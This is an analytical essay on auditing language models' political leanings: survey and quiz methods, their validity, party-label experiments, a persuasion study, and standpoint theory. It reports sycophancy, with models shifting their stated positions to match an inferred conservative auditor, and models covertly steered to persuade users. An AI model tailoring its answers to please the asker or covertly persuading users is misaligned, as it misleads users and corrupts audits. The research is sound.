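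Parameters estimated from voters' answers could misplace a language model on the left-right scale. For example, voters who reject the statement that a certain immigrant group is lazy may also tend to support higher taxes on the rich, so the statement helps to place people. A chat model taught in post-training never to disparage a group would reject the statement whatever it answered about taxes, but scoring it with the β estimated from voters would still move it to the left. The difficulty α may also differ, because a model that has learned to avoid taking sides may agree with fewer statements than a voter with similar leanings would.

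Researchers can check for this by comparing how people and models with the same θ answer an item. If their probabilities of giving each answer differ, the item has what psychologists call differential item functioning. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) mentions this check as one advantage of item-response theory, the family of statistical methods that includes the formula above. Applying the check to people and models would require many models with different politics, but the available ones share much of their training data and methods, and most lean the same way.

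The court scale combines 16 justices with 40 models. For 305 of the 1,749 cases, there were no recorded votes by individual justices, so only the models supplied answers. The scale therefore partly reflects how models differ from one another, and a model's position on it is not simply its position among the justices.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of its content, can also distort a comparison, mainly when agreement is more often the answer of one side than the other. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports such an imbalance in the Political Compass, where agreement is right-wing on 36 of the 62 statements and left-wing on 20, and by 25 to 10 on the social axis. The paper estimates that even a mildly acquiescent respondent would move about 0.26 points to the right on a normalised scale. But 0.26 is also the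 surplus of 16 statements divided by 62, which suggests that the figure describes someone who agrees with everything.

Either way, the imbalance should push an agreeable model to the right. Since models score clearly on the left, the paper concludes that the evidence for a left lean on audit questions is stronger than it looks. This reasoning holds only for models that tend to agree. The same imbalance would push a model that tends to reject sweeping statements to the left, whatever the statements were about. The reversed statements in Faulborn and colleagues' test guard against both tendencies.

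### Stable scores with an uncertain meaning

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. An arithmetic test made of long word problems might give each pupil the same mark every time and still measure mostly reading ability. Researchers usually check whether a test agrees with other tests of the same thing and whether it predicts behaviour that the thing should affect.

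Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three online quizzes: the Political Compass, 8 Values, and SapplyValues, which scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. Each model took each quiz ten times, with its memory cleared between runs, and the researchers entered its answers on the quizzes' own websites. On the axes the researchers report, differences between models accounted for 90 to 96 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the rest. Nearly all the models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, and none fell in either right-wing quarter.

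The ten runs used the same instructions each time, which limits what this stability means. *Navigating the digital spectrum* splits the variance of a Political Compass coordinate C into two parts, where s is the version of the prompt:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The variation in a model's result has two parts. The first is how much the result varies when researchers repeat the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is how much the average result changes from one prompt to another. Sakhawat and colleagues measured only the first, but the second can be large. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) describes earlier work in which models' answers flipped when the models had to use the quiz's multiple-choice format, and changed again after small rewordings or when the models could answer freely.

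Sakhawat and colleagues then compared the models' scores across the quizzes to see whether the results were consistent. A correlation of 1 or −1 between two axes would mean that a model's score on one exactly predicts its score on the other, and 0 would mean that the scores are unrelated.

| Political Compass axis | SapplyValues axis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Economic | 0.55 |
| Social (libertarian to authoritarian) | Authority | 0.05 |
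| Social (libertarian to authoritarian) | Cultural progressivism | −0.64 |

The two economic axes agree only moderately. Among these models, the Political Compass's social axis, which is meant to measure authoritarianism, mostly tracked cultural conservatism and had almost no relation to the other quiz's measure of authority. An auditor who uses this axis to call one model more "libertarian" than another may have found only that it is more culturally progressive.

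There are two reasons for caution. Correlations shrink when respondents are alike, and these models were very alike. Sakhawat and colleagues also tested no people, so their data can't show whether a flaw in the Political Compass is general or specific to models. The test may confuse authority with cultural conservatism for everybody, which would make it a poor test, or only for models, which would mean it lacks measurement invariance. The audit also describes the scores as political identity, although its Political Compass instructions to each model said, "This is NOT about your personal beliefs."

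Faulborn and colleagues ranked eleven older models on both the Political Compass and political questions from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used and documented for decades. Their figures imply that the two questionnaires put 47 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order on economics, and 44 on culture. That is reasonable agreement, but about one pair in six changes order depending on the questionnaire. The Political Compass also exaggerated some models' leans, most clearly that of GPT-3.5.

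Wachter and colleagues make the more basic objection that most tests give a model no way to decline to answer. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues, had eight experts and peers review them, and let six models respond in free text. The six were GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, each in its ordinary version, one fine-tuned to be liberal, and one fine-tuned to be conservative. Another language model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

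The first stage of the analysis used the ideal-point formula to model the probability that a reply avoids the question. The second placed the remaining replies on a scale from left to right, allowing the step from "disagree" to "agree" to be larger for some statements than for others.

| Version | GPT-3.5: replies avoiding a position | Llama 3.2 1B: replies avoiding a position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 55.0% |
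| Fine-tuned liberal | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned conservative | 1.7% | 12.6% |

When the ordinary versions did take a position, they scored between their liberal and conservative counterparts. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less ideological than earlier tests suggested. The avoidance rates are good evidence that forced answers hide an important difference in behavior. A forced choice could give the same score to a model that declines to take a position nine times out of ten and a voter who agrees with the liberal side nine times out of ten.

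The result on direction is weaker. GPT-3.5's position on the scale is based on the roughly 7 percent of replies in which it took a side. Wachter and colleagues set the ends of the scale with two models they had deliberately made partisan, so "balanced" means only that a model falls somewhere between those two. The scale is built from models' answers alone, so it doesn't show where ordinary liberals and conservatives would fall. The researchers call the work a pilot study, and the two models they hadn't made partisan are now well behind current ones.

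### Whether the score predicts anything

A legislator's ideal point is informative because it predicts future votes. A model's score would be informative in the same way if it predicted what the model does outside the questionnaire.

Sakhawat and colleagues had their models judge the political slant of about 1,000 news articles. A model's economic score was almost uncorrelated (0.065) with its errors on economic news. This is a rather indirect test, since a committed socialist may be good at recognising a conservative article. The models shared some errors. They tended to label neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19 percent of far-left articles but only 2 percent of far-right ones.

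Ordinary conversation is closer to what users see. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 of people's political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and sent each user's question to five newer models. Three other language models judged whether the replies were liberal, conservative or neutral. In the 883 conversations with complete judgements, most of each model's replies were neutral, but every model gave more liberal replies than conservative ones. The difference ranged from 6 percentage points for the original GPT replies to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3.

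The direction of the lean carried over from the survey to conversation, but the order of the models was less predictable. OpenAI's models were among the most consistently liberal in the structured tests, yet the original GPT replies had the smallest lean in conversation. This is weak evidence about any single model, because the GPT versions differed between the two comparisons and the three judges agreed only modestly.

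The persuasion experiment is a more direct test, because Aldahoul and colleagues used the scores to choose the models. They gave 1,523 Americans one proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they picked models from the conservative and liberal ends of their own rankings. In the steered conditions, a hidden instruction told the model to argue for its assigned side. In the unsteered conditions, the model only had to stay on the topic and behave naturally. In the other two conditions, the participant talked to a model that presented both sides or to no model. They randomly assigned the condition separately for each topic, so the same person could discuss taxes with a steered model and policing with none. After each three-minute conversation, the participant said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

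| Comparison | Shift towards the model's side | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered models | −0.2 percentage points | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) |
| Steered compared with unsteered | +10.6 percentage points | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) |
| Steered and unsteered together | +3.5 percentage points | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so the study's headline figure of 3.5 points averages a large effect from steered models with no detectable effect from unsteered ones. Talking to a model from the conservative end of the ranking rather than the liberal end made no measurable difference unless the model was instructed to argue.

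Before collecting the data, the researchers set an odds ratio of roughly 1.56 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. The interval for unsteered models excludes an effect of that size, so the result was not simply due to having too few participants. A smaller effect remains possible. The experiment measured opinions immediately after one short conversation, so an effect that builds up over months of use also remains possible. Leaving out the 391 cases in which the participant sent no message hardly changed the result.

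The scores may have failed to predict persuasion because participants never encountered the models' measured positions, rather than because they resisted them. Only half of the unsteered conversations ended on the side that the model's score implied, compared with 60 percent of the steered ones. A model that answers "Oppose" when a survey allows only one word may give arguments for both sides when somebody asks about the same policy in conversation.

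The experiment supports Aldahoul and colleagues' concern about influence on users when a model has been instructed to persuade them. Without such instructions, a model's left-right score did not detectably predict which way users' views would shift.

### What the instruments agree on

Defenders of these tests can accept most of this criticism and still point out that different tests find a lean in the same direction. The three quizzes that Sakhawat and colleagues used put nearly all the models on the left. Faulborn and colleagues used better survey questions and reversed statements, and found no model clearly on the right. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the Political Compass by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on a range of tests. It acknowledges that a fixed set of answers misses much of what a model would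 express freely, but defends the quiz as a consistent way to compare many models.

Agreement among the quizzes is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a format, a Western outlook and many of the same issues. A model that rejects harsh statements could score on the left on all of them for that reason alone. But an explanation based only on the questionnaires would not easily account for the results of the replayed conversations or the study in which Democrats and Republicans both saw most models' answers as left-leaning, since neither used a quiz. The avoidance that Wachter and colleagues found is compatible with these results, since a model can decline most questions and still lean left when it answers.

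The evidence for which way a model leans is much better than the evidence for how far it leans or how it ranks against others. An auditor can report that GPT-4o answered a voter survey to the left of the average strong Democrat. To claim that GPT-4o is more left-wing than that Democrat, the auditor would also need evidence that the questions measure the same thing in both.

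## Partisanship as policy agreement and as group identity

Several audits compare language models with "strong Democrats". Surveys identify these voters by asking whether they usually think of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican or something else, and then whether they do so strongly, not by asking about their views on policy. A voter can call herself a strong Democrat and oppose half of the party's programme. Aldahoul and colleagues placed chat models to the left of such voters by comparing the models' policy answers with those of people who had also named a group they belong to. "Partisan" can describe either the policy answers or the group membership, and a model could give the policy answers without belonging to the group.

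### What belonging to a party involves

The survey question became standard through *The American Voter* (1960), which Converse wrote with Angus Campbell, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes. They treated party identification as an emotional attachment to a group. People often inherited it from their parents, it seldom changed, and it influenced how they saw new events and candidates. *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002), by Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler, compares party identification with religious affiliation. They argue that people have an image of what Democrats and Republicans are like, and side with the party whose supporters seem more like them. A Republican can remain one after the party changes its position on free trade, just as a Catholic can disagree with the bishops about contraception and remain a Catholic.

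Some political scientists reject this account. Morris Fiorina argued in 1981 that party identification is closer to a running tally of each party's performance, which voters revise as they learn more. On his view, a partisan needs a memory and a habit of judging governments, but not much group feeling.

The identity account predicts several observable signs of partisanship, but a chat model doesn't belong to a party, so researchers can't know in advance which side is "its own". They have to infer its side by testing whether the model supports a policy more when a particular party's name is attached to it.

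| Sign | In a voter | In a model that belongs to no party |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Calls herself a Democrat | Easy to ask, but the answer may only repeat what post-training or the prompt supplied |
| Loyalty | Stays with the party, or changes her own view, when the party reverses its position | Testable: does support for a policy follow the label? |
| Warmth to her own side | Judges a proposal more kindly when her party makes it | Testable: does one side's name reliably raise support? |
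| Hostility to the other side | Judges the same proposal more harshly when the rival party makes it | Testable: does one side's name reliably lower support? |
| Feeling | Pride in a win, distress at a defeat | Not testable from answers alone |

### Agreement with no party to belong to

Policy agreement is easier to measure than group identity. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) compared models' answers to German policy statements with those of six parties. ChatGPT-4.0 agreed with the Greens on 73.5 percent of statements, the Social Democrats on 70.4 percent and the Left on 67.3 percent. Its agreement was about 50 percent with both the Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP, and 36.7 percent with the far-right AfD. Its similar rates of agreement with three rival parties suggest that policy agreement alone is not enough for partisanship.

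*Large Means Left* (2025) reached a similar result by converting models' agreement with German parties into seats in the Bundestag. Parties on the right got a few seats, and the centre and the left split the rest about evenly. The models also agreed closely with parties that few Germans vote for, such as Volt and the animal-welfare party. The paper points out that real voters also vote strategically, which models have no reason to do. Party identity is another reason why voters concentrate on a few parties, since lifelong Social Democrats don't switch to Volt just because its policies match their views slightly better.

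*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of motions, all voted on in real legislatures: 2,701 from the Netherlands with the votes of 15 parties, 10,584 from Norway with 9 parties, and 2,480 from Spain with 10. The researchers kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for it. They then had eight general models, plus one specialised model each for Norwegian and Spanish, vote for or against each motion, with abstention also allowed for the Spanish motions.

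In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. The Dutch models voted least often with the PVV and Forum for Democracy. The Spanish models agreed very little with the conservative PP and even less with Vox, which is further right. Acquiescence could explain part of this pattern if the left-wing parties also voted "for" more often.

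Chen and colleagues also projected the models onto two scales that political scientists use to rate European parties, one economic and one cultural. In the Netherlands, the models landed near the centre-left on economics. On the cultural scale, where higher numbers are more traditional, they scored about 5 to 6, closer to the Christian Democrats than to the progressive parties, which score 1 to 2. This fits poorly with the paper's summary that models adopt progressive cultural values, and it leaves the models without an obvious Dutch party.

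GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini usually gave almost all the probability to one of the two permitted words. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest strong and stable ideological commitments, but it differs from the strength of a strong Democrat's attachment to the party. A probability near 1 means that the model will nearly always produce the same word, and it could be just as high for a motion on a nonpartisan subject such as road signs.

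### One policy under several labels

Researchers distinguish policy agreement from group loyalty by holding the policy fixed and changing the party that appears to support it. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed American students a welfare proposal that was either very generous or very harsh. Without a party label, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told the students which party backed the proposal, they mostly followed their own party, even when it backed the version they would otherwise have opposed. They also tended to deny that the label had influenced them.

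In later experiments with people, however, citizens who had information about a policy gave it at least as much weight as the party label, and labels from the opposing party moved people more than labels from their own (reviewed in Yeste, Greco and colleagues, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, 2026). A model that reacted only to a rival's name would therefore not be so different from many voters.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), an early application to models, repeated a study in which human coders had marked statements by Austrian parties as positive, neutral or negative, sometimes with the party's name attached. The Social Democrats' name made models 6.7 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and the Greens' name had a larger effect. Party names appeared to influence the models more than they influenced the human coders. But the task was to classify a text's tone,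 and a coder can infer from the Greens' name that a statement was probably meant positively without liking the Greens.

Chen and colleagues ran the design on votes. They presented every motion without a party and then once under the name of each party in that parliament, so a Dutch motion went to each model 16 times. Their Entity Bias Index measures the change in support:

EBI(x) = (1/n) Σ [R(x, i) − R(−, i)] × 100%

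Here n is the number of motions. R(x, i) is 1 if the model votes for motion i when the motion carries party x's name and 0 if it votes against, and R(−, i) is its vote when no party is named. If a model votes for 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and for 540 when they all carry the PVV's name, its index for the PVV is −6 percent.

Negative effects were stronger than positive ones and followed ideology more closely. Naming a right-wing party lowered support in most models. These parties included the Dutch PVV and VVD, the Norwegian Conservatives and Progress Party, and the Spanish PP and Vox. GPT-4o mini responded especially negatively to the right in all three countries. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the pattern. All the models are old or small by current standards, so the size of the effect in today's chat models is unknown.

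Support for left-wing parties was much less consistent. Some left and centre-left party names raised support in the Netherlands, mainly in Llama 2 7B, but in the same model so did the name of the Dutch farmers' party BBB and those of all the Spanish parties, regardless of ideology. Support fell for almost all Spanish parties in DeepSeek 7B and for nearly all Norwegian ones in Mistral 7B. Shifts across all or nearly all of a country's parties look like reactions to the presence of any party name, so only differences between parties can count as evidence of taking sides.

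The negative response to the right is such a difference, but it has two possible explanations. A party's name might trigger the disapproval that people often express when they write about that party. It might also be evidence of what the motion means. A call to "review asylum procedures" probably means something different from the PVV than from the Greens, and a careful legislator with no loyalties would take that into account. Tests with real party names can't separate the two explanations. Invented parties with a stated programme would help, because they supply the information without the reputation. Yeste and colleagues mention similar earlier work, in which the name of a politician changed how models classified the sentiment of a sentence, but fictional names did so less. Reputation therefore seems to explain part of the effect, at least in sentiment tasks.

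The index also averages over all motions. Cohen's result depended on cases in which the party label conflicted with the policy's content, such as a harsh welfare proposal attributed to the Democrats. To find party loyalty in a model, we would want to know whether attaching a left-wing party's name to a right-wing motion makes the model support a motion it would otherwise reject. An average over every motion mixes these cases with thousands of others.

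### Simulated voters who take sides

Yeste and colleagues came closer to giving a model a political side of its own. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b play 791 invented people, each with a short biography and scores for either moral or cultural values. These characters judged 1,075 posts on X by three Spanish leaders: the Socialist prime minister Pedro Sánchez, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the PP and Santiago Abascal of Vox. The researchers removed the names of leaders and parties from the posts, then showed each post anonymously and under each leader's name. In a separate conversation, they asked each character where it stood on the left-right spectrum.

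The table gives the change from the anonymous version, on a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support).

| Characters | Sánchez's name | Feijóo's name | Abascal's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

Left-wing characters were most lenient toward Sánchez, and right-wing characters toward Feijóo. This resembles partisanship, although the prompts for judging posts gave the characters no party or position on the left-right scale. The model had evidently learned which politicians people with certain values tend to dislike. The result weakens the case for treating such a pattern as a sign of group identity, because the pattern appeared in characters who had no group.

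Hostility toward the other side's leaders again outweighed warmth toward one's own. A leader's name rarely made his own side more favourable. In the clearest exception, left-wing characters supported posts about the economy slightly more (by 0.04) under Sánchez's name. On corruption, every leader's name reduced support in every group, and Sánchez's name reduced it among left-wing characters as much as Feijóo's did.

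Part of that penalty may come from implausible pairings of posts and names. Feijóo and Abascal wrote 241 of the 268 posts on corruption, so many of the posts presumably attacked Sánchez's government and would make little sense under his name. Across all topics, the penalty was largest for implausible attributions and smallest when the name was the true author's. But mismatch can't explain the whole penalty, since right-wing characters also penalized Feijóo's name on corruption posts.

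The content of the posts mattered far more than the names. With no name attached, Sánchez's posts had an average score of 0.47, Feijóo's 0.28 and Abascal's −0.35. The gap between Sánchez and Abascal was 0.82, while the average effects of their names differed by 0.09. Some of the 0.82 gap may come from posts whose authors were recognisable without a name. Even so, these characters mostly followed the content, unlike Cohen's students, who followed the label when it conflicted with the content.

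The researchers then compared the characters with 48 monthly surveys by Spain's public polling institute. Among right-wing respondents, the order of the three leaders matched the characters' order in every survey up to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 since then, because real right-wing voters had moved towards Abascal. This is only one model, and a ranking of three leaders is easy to match by chance or from general knowledge. Still, the model's knowledge ends in June 2024, so the timing is what we would expect if the characters' likes and dislikes came from its training text.

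### "We" and "they" without a named group

All these effects depend on a name in the prompt. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested for group bias without such a name. The researchers had models continue sentences that began with "We are" or "They are" and classified the results as positive, neutral or negative. Nearly all the base models, and some of the post-trained ones, wrote more positively after "We are" and more negatively after "They are". Further training on posts by American partisans made the "They are" sentences more hostile.

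A preference for the in-group remains when the prompt names no group, but it is unclear whose preference it is. "We" and "they" in such sentences depend on who is supposed to be writing, such as a company announcing that "we are delighted" or a football fan complaining that "they are cheats". A network that predicts text well will reproduce this preference for any speaker, including speakers on opposite sides. Party identity requires a "we" that stays the same from one sentence to the next, which the sentence-completion test doesn't measure.

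### Loyalty and learned association

The assistant persona might supply a stable "we", but its political positions change easily. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* reports that after a one-sentence introduction from a "conservative Republican", GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to the Democrats on only 14 to 15 percent of questions. We would not call a Democrat loyal to her party if she adopted Republican positions whenever a Republican asked for her view.

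The party-cue studies do support the existence of a learned association, in which naming a right-wing party or politician lowers a model's approval of an otherwise identical text. The nearest human equivalent is negative partisanship, in which voters are moved mainly by dislike of the other side. But the likeness is limited because a negative partisan usually wants the other party to lose, while the experiments measure only a shift in the model's answers.

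Fiorina's running tally may describe the association better than the identity account does. A model's response to "Vox" could, like a tally, be a summary of verdicts on Vox. But other people reached those verdicts, and the model can't revise the summary from experience after training ends. The Spanish surveys suggest roughly this.

If a ministry used GPT-4o mini to screen proposals, the PVV's motions would do worse because of the party's name, just as they would with a hostile official, so "partisan" is a fair word for that treatment. But the treatment gives us no reason to expect the model to act like a partisan in other ways, such as defending an ally in a scandal or following the party when it reverses its policy. To test whether a model follows such reversals, researchers could choose a policy it reliably supports, tell it that the left-wing parties have turned against the policy and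 the right-wing parties have adopted it, and see whether the model turns against it too.

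## Whether a model speaks from a standpoint

People's place in society affects their politics even if they never join a party. Their occupation, income and gender also affect what they notice. In the 1970s, feminist scholars began to develop standpoint theory, an account of how social position affects knowledge. Writers on AI now borrow its vocabulary to ask what standpoint a chat model speaks from.

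### How a standpoint differs from a position

Standpoint theory has Marxist roots. Georg Lukács, following Hegel and Marx, argued that workers have a better starting point for understanding capitalism than the owners of capital. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock extended the argument to women in 1983. Love of All Wisdom's *the self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025) quotes her argument that if two groups lead materially opposed lives, each will tend to see the world as an inversion of what the other sees.

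People with less power often have to learn the views of those with more power as well as their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives the example of Māori, who had to learn English to survive colonisation, while the colonisers could manage without the Māori language. It also describes Terri Elliot's example of a building with steps at the front, which one visitor sees as an entrance and another, in a wheelchair, sees as a stack of stairs with no ramp.

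From her position, the second visitor notices something that the first misses, but she doesn't yet have a standpoint. Sandra Harding, a philosopher of science, wrote in 1991 that anyone can have a perspective just by opening their eyes, whereas a standpoint is "an achievement" that requires struggle. Suppose the wheelchair user meets other people who can't get into public buildings, and together they work out who decides how entrances are designed and campaign for ramps. They would then share a critical understanding of the arrangement that keeps them out, which is closer to what Harding meant.

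The struggle matters because people in a bad position often accept other people's account of it. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about the stereotype of the "Mammy", a Black servant who is obedient and devoted to the white family that employs her. Such images influenced everyone, including Black women, and encouraged people to blame Black women for their own oppression. To reject the images, Black women had to work together to define themselves. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Alison Wylie doubts that any advocate of standpoint theory has claimed that women automatically have special knowledge.

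*Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich, 2025) gives the example of overnight workers in Seattle and Kansas City. They share an inverted sleep schedule and have trouble finding an open coffee shop, so they know things about a city that day workers don't. These shared circumstances give them a social location, but to have a standpoint they would also have to examine critically how that location affects what they know.

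Liam Kofi Bright wants to drop this requirement because he fears it lets academics decide in advance what marginalised people ought to think. He defines a group's standpoint as the view that would win a majority vote among its affected members. Milanovich objects that a group may have absorbed some of its beliefs from the social order that disadvantages it, so a vote can't replace criticism of those beliefs.

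Donna Haraway applied the idea of a located knower to objectivity in general. She attacked the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere" and held that we see more by looking from a particular place and taking responsibility for what we see. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) opens with her definition of feminist objectivity as "situated knowledges".

### What a language model lacks

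On the classic account, a language model plainly has no standpoint. It has never been kept out of a building by a staircase, or worked out with others why the staircase is there. It may explain the Mammy stereotype well if its training text included discussions of Collins, but so can a student who has read her. The student could go further, because most standpoint theorists allow people outside an oppressed group to help develop its standpoint, but she would have to take part in the group's work, which requires more than writing an explanation on request.

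A model doesn't speak from a standpoint under Bright's definition either. A model might predict how night-shift workers would vote on a new bus timetable, but it would be reporting their standpoint, as a pollster does. It would have no vote of its own, since the timetable doesn't affect it. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, and calls this practice "technocratic ventriloquism".

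A social location is easier to have than a standpoint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, a person's social location consists of the identities others ascribe to her, her relations and roles, and the interests that come with those roles. A chat model has the role of assistant, and users may ascribe a gender or a nationality to it. But an office assistant normally wants to be paid and to keep her job, and we have no evidence that a chat model has comparable interests.

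"Positionality" is a broader term for the social and institutional location from which someone speaks, whether or not they reflect on it. Applied to models, the term draws attention to the people and companies that put the words together. Whether a model has positionality therefore depends less on its inner life than on how it came to give its answers. There are three competing accounts of how that happens.

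### The neutral instrument

One view is that a model speaks from no standpoint. *From Bias to Positionality* attributes this view to the companies that sell chat models. It says they present the models as even-handed instruments without positions of their own, apart from some bias that further work can reduce. The statements that Google and Anthropic gave the Washington Post only partly fit this description. Both companies described balance as a goal, which a company can pursue without believing that its product has no position.

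Some chat models have more directly denied having a position. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, asked seven models to explain their political answers. Gemini referred to its own "(non-existent) political stance". Meta AI denied identifying as liberal or conservative, then listed support for government intervention among the reasons some of its answers might align with liberal views. The models learned to describe themselves this way in training, so the models' denials are weak evidence that they have no position.

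Balance also requires decisions, even when a model applies its rules fairly. Gemini wrote that it avoids taking a side unless the evidence is "overwhelming and widely accepted". Somebody has to decide which evidence qualifies and, when none does, which sides should be presented. A model that gives two sides on birthright citizenship and one on slavery draws a line that nearly everyone now accepts, but many Americans in 1850 would have drawn it elsewhere.

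### The view from everywhere

Neuman and colleagues see a model's answers as the product of many human perspectives. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four other models twelve established scales of political attitudes and a new index of seven current issues. To compare scales of different lengths, they divided each score by the length of its scale. They then measured how far each model's scores were from its own estimate of how a typical politically active American would score.

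On average, the models scored 13 percent of the scale to the left of that estimate. GPT-4o scored 34 percent to the left, while Gemini showed no measurable lean. A model's guess about Americans is a poor benchmark, although Neuman and colleagues report nearly the same results when they use the midpoints of the scales instead.

Neuman and colleagues investigated the effect of fine-tuning, their term for post-training, in two ways. First, they asked the models how they would have scored without it. The models' estimates put the average lean at 3 percent instead of 13 percent, and GPT-4o's at 6 percent right instead of 34 percent left. As Neuman and colleagues acknowledge, models have no internal record of what each training stage did. The estimates are therefore guesses, probably based on what people have written about fine-tuning.

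The second method compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with its chat version. The table gives the six largest changes and the Pew result, on which the two versions tied. Negative numbers mean the chat version was further left.

| Scale | Change, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Sexism | −95% |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | −43% |
| Belief that the economic system is fair | −22% |
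| Self-placement from liberal to conservative | −14% |
| Pew ideology index | 0% |
| Party identification | +14% |
| Empathy | +33% |

The chat version scored 11 percent further left than the base model on average across the twelve scales. But its scores moved left on only seven scales and right on four, and without the sexism scale the average change is about 3 percent. The base model had strongly agreed with every statement on that scale, including one that women seek power by getting control over men. This gave it the most extreme score possible, but a habit of agreeing with statements would have produced the same score.

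The base model also strongly agreed that the country needs a mighty leader to destroy "radical new ways and sinfulness", yet it chose the liberal answer to all ten Pew questions. These answers are hard to read as a political outlook, so the comparison is weak evidence about how fine-tuning changes one. Neuman and colleagues treat the 11 percent as support for the models' self-reports, which gave the same average effect. The match could be a coincidence, because the comparison covers only one pair of models and its average depends heavily on one scale.

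### Whether a model is behind the veil of ignorance

Neuman and colleagues don't think the lean is an error to correct. They suggest that because models lack a gender, class or ethnicity in the human sense, models tend to speak as an "every-person" and look for the best outcome for all concerned. The researchers compare this with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

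Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life. A rich man who doesn't know he is rich can't design the tax system to suit himself. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off.

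Others have drawn different conclusions from the same ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of becoming any of the n people in a society, who maximises expected well-being:

EU = (1/n) Σ u(i)

Here u(i) is the well-being of person i. Suppose a society of ten people has two possible tax systems. Under the first, nine people have a well-being of 10 and one has 1. Under the second, everyone has 8. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first system because its average is higher, at 9.1 compared with 8. Rawls's principle favours the second because its worst-off person has 8 instead of 1. So even if a model did reason from behind a veil of ignorance, that wouldn't explain a lean towards redistribution without a further assumption about how the model treats risk.

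But people behind the veil have identities, even though they don't know them. They will have to live in the society they design, and any of them might turn out to be the tenth person, so they have a selfish reason to protect that person. A language model won't be anyone in that society. Neuman, who developed the comparison further in 2026, agrees that a model suffers no material consequences when taxes rise or jobs disappear. It therefore lacks one motive for favouring the rich or the poor, but it also lacks the motive that makes Rawls's choosers take the worst-off seriously.

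Neuman and colleagues describe something closer to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an informed observer with no stake in the outcome. But an observer without a stake can still be one-sided. A foreign judge with nothing to gain from a dispute between landlords and tenants may decide it badly if she has read only what the landlords wrote.

A model's training data also contains far more text by some people than by others. Neuman concedes that literate, affluent and well-connected people produce and preserve more text, that many collections favour English, and that marginalised groups may appear mainly through outsiders' descriptions. Harsanyi's chooser gives each person the same weight, 1/n, but training gives people's writings very unequal weights, which also depend on repetition, filtering and later fine-tuning. For example, a model could learn about domestic servants from a thousand memoirs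 by their employers and a handful by the servants themselves.

The 2026 paper presents the comparison as an inversion of Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls's choosers approach impartiality by setting their identities aside, whereas a model may approach it by accumulating representations of many identities, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". This avoids one objection to the veil, that people who forget their race may also forget what racism does to its victims. But standpoint theorists don't claim that adding up every perspective produces the best view. Averaging the families' memoirs with the servants', for example, would leave the Mammy stereotype largely intact.

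The evidence from Neuman and colleagues also contains a conflict. They say the lean results from adding up tens of trillions of pieces of human text. But the models themselves estimate that most of it came from fine-tuning, in which a few companies and their raters decide what a good answer is. The more accurate those estimates are, the less the lean comes from human writing as a whole.

Neuman separates four processes that could produce impartial-sounding answers: reasoning that actually ignores identity, averaging over the training text, repeating the norms of educated and professional writing, and using the inclusive language that post-training rewards. To distinguish them, he proposes asking a model to judge a policy with no assigned identity, when told that it is rich or poor, and when it does not know which place in society it will occupy.

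He also proposes inventing groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, and giving each a size, an income and a level of health. If a model's decision changes when the same groups have familiar names, the model is responding to the names. Another test would make a historically dominant group the poorest and check whether the model still favours the group people usually describe as disadvantaged. The paper presents these tests as a research programme, so the view from everywhere remains a hypothesis.

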